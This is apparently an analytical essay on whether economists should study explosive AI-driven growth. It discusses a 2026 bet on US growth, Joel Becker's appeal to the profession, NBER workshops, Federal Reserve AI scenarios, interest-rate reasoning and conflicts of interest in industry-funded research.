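To make their August 2026 bet, Moll's side and MacAskill's side had to agree on a specific growth threshold, which they did in two days on the social network X. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person grows by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues would be fast enough. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill put up $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against them, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000.

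If *p* is the probability of such growth, the bet is fair when MacAskill's side can expect to win as much as it loses:

*p* × $240,000 = (1 − *p*) × $60,000

This gives *p* = 20%. If both sides care only about expected dollars, MacAskill's side must think the chance is above 20% and Moll's side must think it is below. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine, which seems right given how much money is involved.

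However, the bet shows much less about their beliefs than this calculation suggests. It sets only an upper limit on Moll's probability and a lower limit on MacAskill's. Moll would accept these terms whether he thought the chance was 1% or 15%, and MacAskill whether he thought it was 25% or 90%. The size of the stakes is also a poor measure of confidence, because it depends partly on each person's wealth. Ho provided five-sixths of the money on his side, but this doesn't mean he is five times as sure as Moll. People may also bet partly for publicity, or to show that they take their own arguments seriously.

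A dollar would probably also be worth less in a boom. MacAskill's side collects only if the economy has grown enormously, when the winners may already be much richer and have less use for the money. If a dollar is worth half as much to everyone in that world, the $240,000 is worth $120,000 in today's terms, and the break-even probability rises from 20% to 33%. Moll could think there was a 30% chance of explosive growth and still be right to take the bet. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone soon after the boom would have even less reason to bet on it, since they would have little time to spend the winnings.

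The deadline also matters. A forecaster might be 90% sure of explosive growth by 2050 but give it only a 5% chance by the end of 2033. That forecaster agrees with MacAskill about the long run but should take Moll's side of the bet.

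## Does engaging economists pay off in research and policy?

Whether it is worth trying to interest economists in explosive growth is a separate question from how likely such growth is. Someone who gives it a 5% chance may still want the US Treasury to have a plan for it, while someone who thinks it almost certain may believe that lawyers, diplomats or computer scientists would make better use of the same time and money. Debates have barely changed anyone's probabilities, so the case for engaging economists rests mainly on their research and their influence on governments.

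### What economists can offer

Economists have unusual access to power. They staff central banks, treasuries and budget offices, and the US president has had a Council of Economic Advisers since 1946. If AI displaced millions of workers within a few years, officials would ask economists for advice whether or not those economists had thought about the possibility beforehand.

Economists also know how to tell causes from coincidences. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, a briefing from a nonprofit that works on AI's economic effects, reports that employers attributed about 40% of layoffs in May 2026 to AI, compared with 4.5% across 2025. But a company that hired too many people would rather blame AI for layoffs than admit the mistake. An economist could check whether AI caused the layoffs by comparing firms that adopted it early with similar firms that adopted it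 later. Much of this work remains to be done, since prominent economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment.

Joel Becker makes the most direct appeal to the profession in *Economists, mobilize*. Becker left academic economics and works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. He borrows his main argument from Cunningham, now a colleague. The argument is that AI has more than a 10% chance of outperforming people at virtually all nonphysical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock, and that economists should therefore treat it as urgently as they treated the Second World War or COVID. An economist who expects 4% growth could accept all of this, because it includes no claim about growth.

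Becker compares economists to his family, who laughed in March 2020 when he flew home to London in a mask and gloves. The comparison is a little unfair because he chose a warning that came true. In 1976, by contrast, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never happened.

Becker's list of research projects is more useful than the analogy. He wants trials of AI in real technical work that randomly assign who may use AI on which tasks. In a 2025 trial he ran with three colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. A survey of their opinions would have wrongly suggested that AI sped them up. He also wants surveys that follow the same workers over time, and contests in which people and AI attempt the same open-ended tasks and experts judge the results. Theorists could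 explain why AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at similar ones, and work out which data AI companies should disclose.

His priorities are how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about both. He considers studies of how older AI systems affected particular jobs much less important. This ranking makes sense if AI companies are about to gain enormous productive power. If adoption is slow, as Moll and Imas expect, studies of ordinary firms would be more useful to governments. *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) lists broader priorities, including more forecasts of economic effects and better measures of what AI can do.

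### Private agreement

Becker says he knows tenured professors at top-ten economics departments who privately agree with Cunningham's argument. He hopes to start a preference cascade, in which people who have been hiding an opinion reveal it once enough others have.

Suppose a department has ten economists who privately hold the same view. One will speak up unprompted, another once one colleague has spoken, another once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten will eventually speak. But if the second economist waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first will speak. Private opinion is the same in both cases, so silence is poor evidence of what economists think.

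However, Becker doesn't name these professors or say how many there are. Economists can also agree with him without expecting explosive growth. The median economist in the 2026 survey expected growth of only 3.5% even if AI surpassed people at most tasks. Speaking up may also be getting easier, since more than 200 economists signed a public statement about AI in July.

### Workshops, books and jobs

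The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States, held its first conference on AI in 2017. A smaller workshop on transformative AI met at Asilomar, California, in March 2024, according to the *ETAI White Paper* (2024). The NBER held its own workshop on the subject at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, and the University of Chicago Press published the papers as a book in 2026.

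The Stanford authors could take transformative AI as given without first arguing that it was likely. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for example, examined how governments could raise money if wages shrank. Their answer was to shift taxes from labor to consumption, and later to tax autonomous AI systems directly. But the NBER doesn't let its authors recommend policies, so the book only offers officials ways to think about such choices.

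Chad Jones asked how much to spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. As Agrawal and colleagues summarize his paper, the best amount probably exceeds 1% of GDP a year, and his baseline estimates are around 16%. The reasoning starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose they value each death avoided at $10 million, a round number close to those US agencies use. Spending 16% of GDP comes to about $14,000 per American. It is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by

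$14,000 / $10,000,000 = 0.14 percentage points

The answer depends heavily on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody knows. But the calculation doesn't require a growth forecast, and an economist can dispute each input.

AI companies and evaluators have also hired economists. Becker notes that many of the most influential researchers on the economics of AI have left universities or never joined them. Companies can offer data that outsiders can't see, and researchers there don't have to wait years for a journal to publish their work. But these economists give up some independence, and universities lose people who could have taught others.

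### The Federal Reserve's scenarios

The clearest sign of official attention comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In June 2026 it announced five task forces, one of which studies how AI and other new technologies affect productivity and jobs. That task force held a conference in San Francisco on November 16. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists 13 panelists, of whom four were economists and seven ran companies or invested in them. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that the economists said companies, rather than the technology, determine how fast AI is adopted, and that they called its use "wide but shallow".

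The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, opened the conference with a speech, *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). Fed staff had begun to work through possible outcomes, and EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) describes three that he presented:

| Scenario | Growth | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Workers and owners share the gains | Stays above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
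| Widespread automation | Faster | Unemployment above its full-employment level |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows as share prices fall, then recovers without the expected gains | Larger rise in unemployment |

Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He said some other outcome would probably prove most accurate.

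The speech is easy to misread because Warsh repeatedly used the term "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The Fed therefore uses it for AI in general, including today's chatbots. Growth "above its long-run average" is also very broad, since it could mean 3% or 30%.

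Still, Warsh did discuss the mechanism behind explosive growth. He said AI might differ from electricity and the combustion engine because it could generate ideas itself, which could keep growth far above average. He also said that American research effort had risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen even more. These figures match those in a 2020 paper by Nick Bloom, Chad Jones and two co-authors. Bloom spoke at the conference and Jones helps lead the task force, so economists' research on growth has reached the head of the central bank.

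### Has any policy changed?

Nobody has shown that this attention changed an interest rate, a budget or a law. In an August speech, Warsh said the task forces' recommendations would come later (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michael Barr, a Fed governor, had used scenarios in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* in May 2025, four months before the Stanford workshop. A Philadelphia Fed (2026) speech in March set out three paths for productivity and what each would mean for interest rates. The Fed might well be doing the same work even if nobody had tried to interest economists in transformative AI.

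Even officials who agree that growth will speed up can disagree about what to do with interest rates. Warsh has suggested that AI could let the economy grow without worsening inflation, which might allow lower rates. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, said that permanently faster productivity growth could raise rates, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Rugaber (2026) reports both views in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*.

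A textbook formula supports Jefferson's view about the long run:

real interest rate = impatience + *σ* × growth in consumption per person

Here *σ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 1.5% gives an interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 5% gives 6%. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to pay them more. A central bank that expected faster growth and cut rates for a long period could therefore cause inflation. Economists can help here, because a forecaster who knows only that growth will rise doesn't know which way interest rates should move.

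Many of Warsh's colleagues worry most about the inflation that data centers are already causing. They want higher interest rates to contain it, a position that doesn't require any view on transformative AI.

### Reasons to spend the effort elsewhere

Becker is asking established economists to change subjects, which takes much less time than training new ones. Many switched to studying COVID within weeks in 2020, although he admits that some of their papers weren't very good. An American doctorate in economics takes about six years, so a student who starts in 2027 will finish around 2033, too late to help anyone prepare if transformative AI arrives by 2030. But training new economists keeps much of its expected value if the date is uncertain. A 50% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2033 cuts the expected benefit of a doctoral program by about half.

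Another worry is that economists' modest numbers will become official ones. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of 20%. A budget office that plans around the median forecast of 2% won't prepare for anything unusual. Endorsement by famous economists could make that number harder to challenge. However, officials who never consult economists about AI will probably extrapolate from past growth and arrive at the same 2%. Asking economists for scenarios is a better remedy than not consulting them, provided officials don't treat the middle scenario as a forecast.

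Other disciplines may know more than economists about the most dangerous outcomes. Political scientists and historians study coups and arms races, and people who understand computer hardware may be better at forecasting AI itself. A mixed team could also catch assumptions that economists share, such as Kulveit's example of secure property rights. These are good reasons to include other disciplines in an "economics of AI", but weaker reasons to exclude economists, since finance ministries will consult them anyway. Talking to policymakers directly may be faster when the goal is a specific law, but they will often ask their own economists whether to believe what they heard.

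The most serious objection is that the danger of people losing control of AI doesn't depend on economic growth. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until AI kills everyone, so an economist who came to agree with him about the danger could keep the same growth forecast. Persuading economists to forecast 30% growth could take years and do nothing to prevent such a disaster.

This objection applies to arguments about growth more than to economics as a whole. Jones's calculation is about safety, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues include safety risks and control over decisions among the nine challenges in their research agenda. Economists also study why competing companies might neglect safety even when all would prefer to be careful. A company that delays a release for testing bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone else.

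Policy proposals already use economic tools. Windfall Trust's briefing *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes Plan A, a proposal for a verified international slowdown of AI. The plan would cap computing power through tradable permits, much as some governments limit pollution. Its economic model produces 50% growth in 2032 but, according to the briefing, ignores most of the obstacles in a real economy. Economists could help with both the permit system and the growth model, even if they thought the slowdown was unnecessary.

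### Who pays the economists?

AI companies benefit when respected economists take their products seriously, because investors and officials may trust a Stanford professor's prediction of a boom more than one from a chief executive with a product to sell. The leaders of the Fed's task force all have ties to companies that profit from AI. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists them as Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies; Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive; and Chad Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation, a charity, support the NBER program behind the Stanford workshop.

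When a related concern came up in Congress, Warsh said that he wanted to hear from outsiders but that "We're not outsourcing anything" and the Fed would make the decisions, FedScoop reports. This is a fair reply about who decides, but it doesn't address which scenarios or data reach the decision-makers, where a conflict of interest would do the most harm.

These ties don't show that the work is biased. Jones's research stresses the obstacles to fast growth, and the extreme scenario that Anthropic published includes high unemployment among office workers, which a company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left out. But alarming results can also serve a company by implying that its product is extremely powerful, so it is hard to detect bias from whether a forecast is cheerful or gloomy.

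Outsiders can check a model if its authors publish the assumptions and let others change them. Company data are harder to check, because when Anthropic or OpenAI reports how people use its systems, only its own staff may be able to see what the report omits. Governments or foundations could pay independent economists to examine the underlying records, with the right to publish their findings.

### What each argument favors

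The arguments favor different kinds of engagement:

| Argument | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Officials rely on economists | Conditional models of taxes, jobs and interest rates |
| Economists can separate causes from coincidences | Measurement |
| Senior economists may agree in private | Persuasion, or an anonymous survey |
| It is too late to build a field | Short measurement projects by established economists |
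| Modest numbers may become official anchors | Conditional models with a wide range of outcomes |
| Other disciplines know more about some dangers | Debate across disciplines about what the models omit |
| Loss of control doesn't depend on growth | Conditional models of safety spending and competition |
| Industry funding may distort research | Measurement with independent money and access to data |

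Conditional models and measurement have the most support, partly because neither requires economists to agree with AI forecasters. A treasury can plan for a collapse in income-tax revenue even if its officials think it unlikely, and a randomized trial is useful to both sides whatever the result. Cunningham's experience suggests that a few hours of debate are worthwhile with economists who have never considered AI that can do every job, but months of debate with people who already understand the arguments and reject them seem a poor use of time.

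Trying to persuade economists is hardest to justify if the aim is to get them to predict 30% growth. Becker's appeal requires them only to accept a 10% chance of AI that outperforms people at nonphysical work. Someone with limited time would do better to argue for that claim, and then ask each economist what researchers in their field would need to know if it were true.
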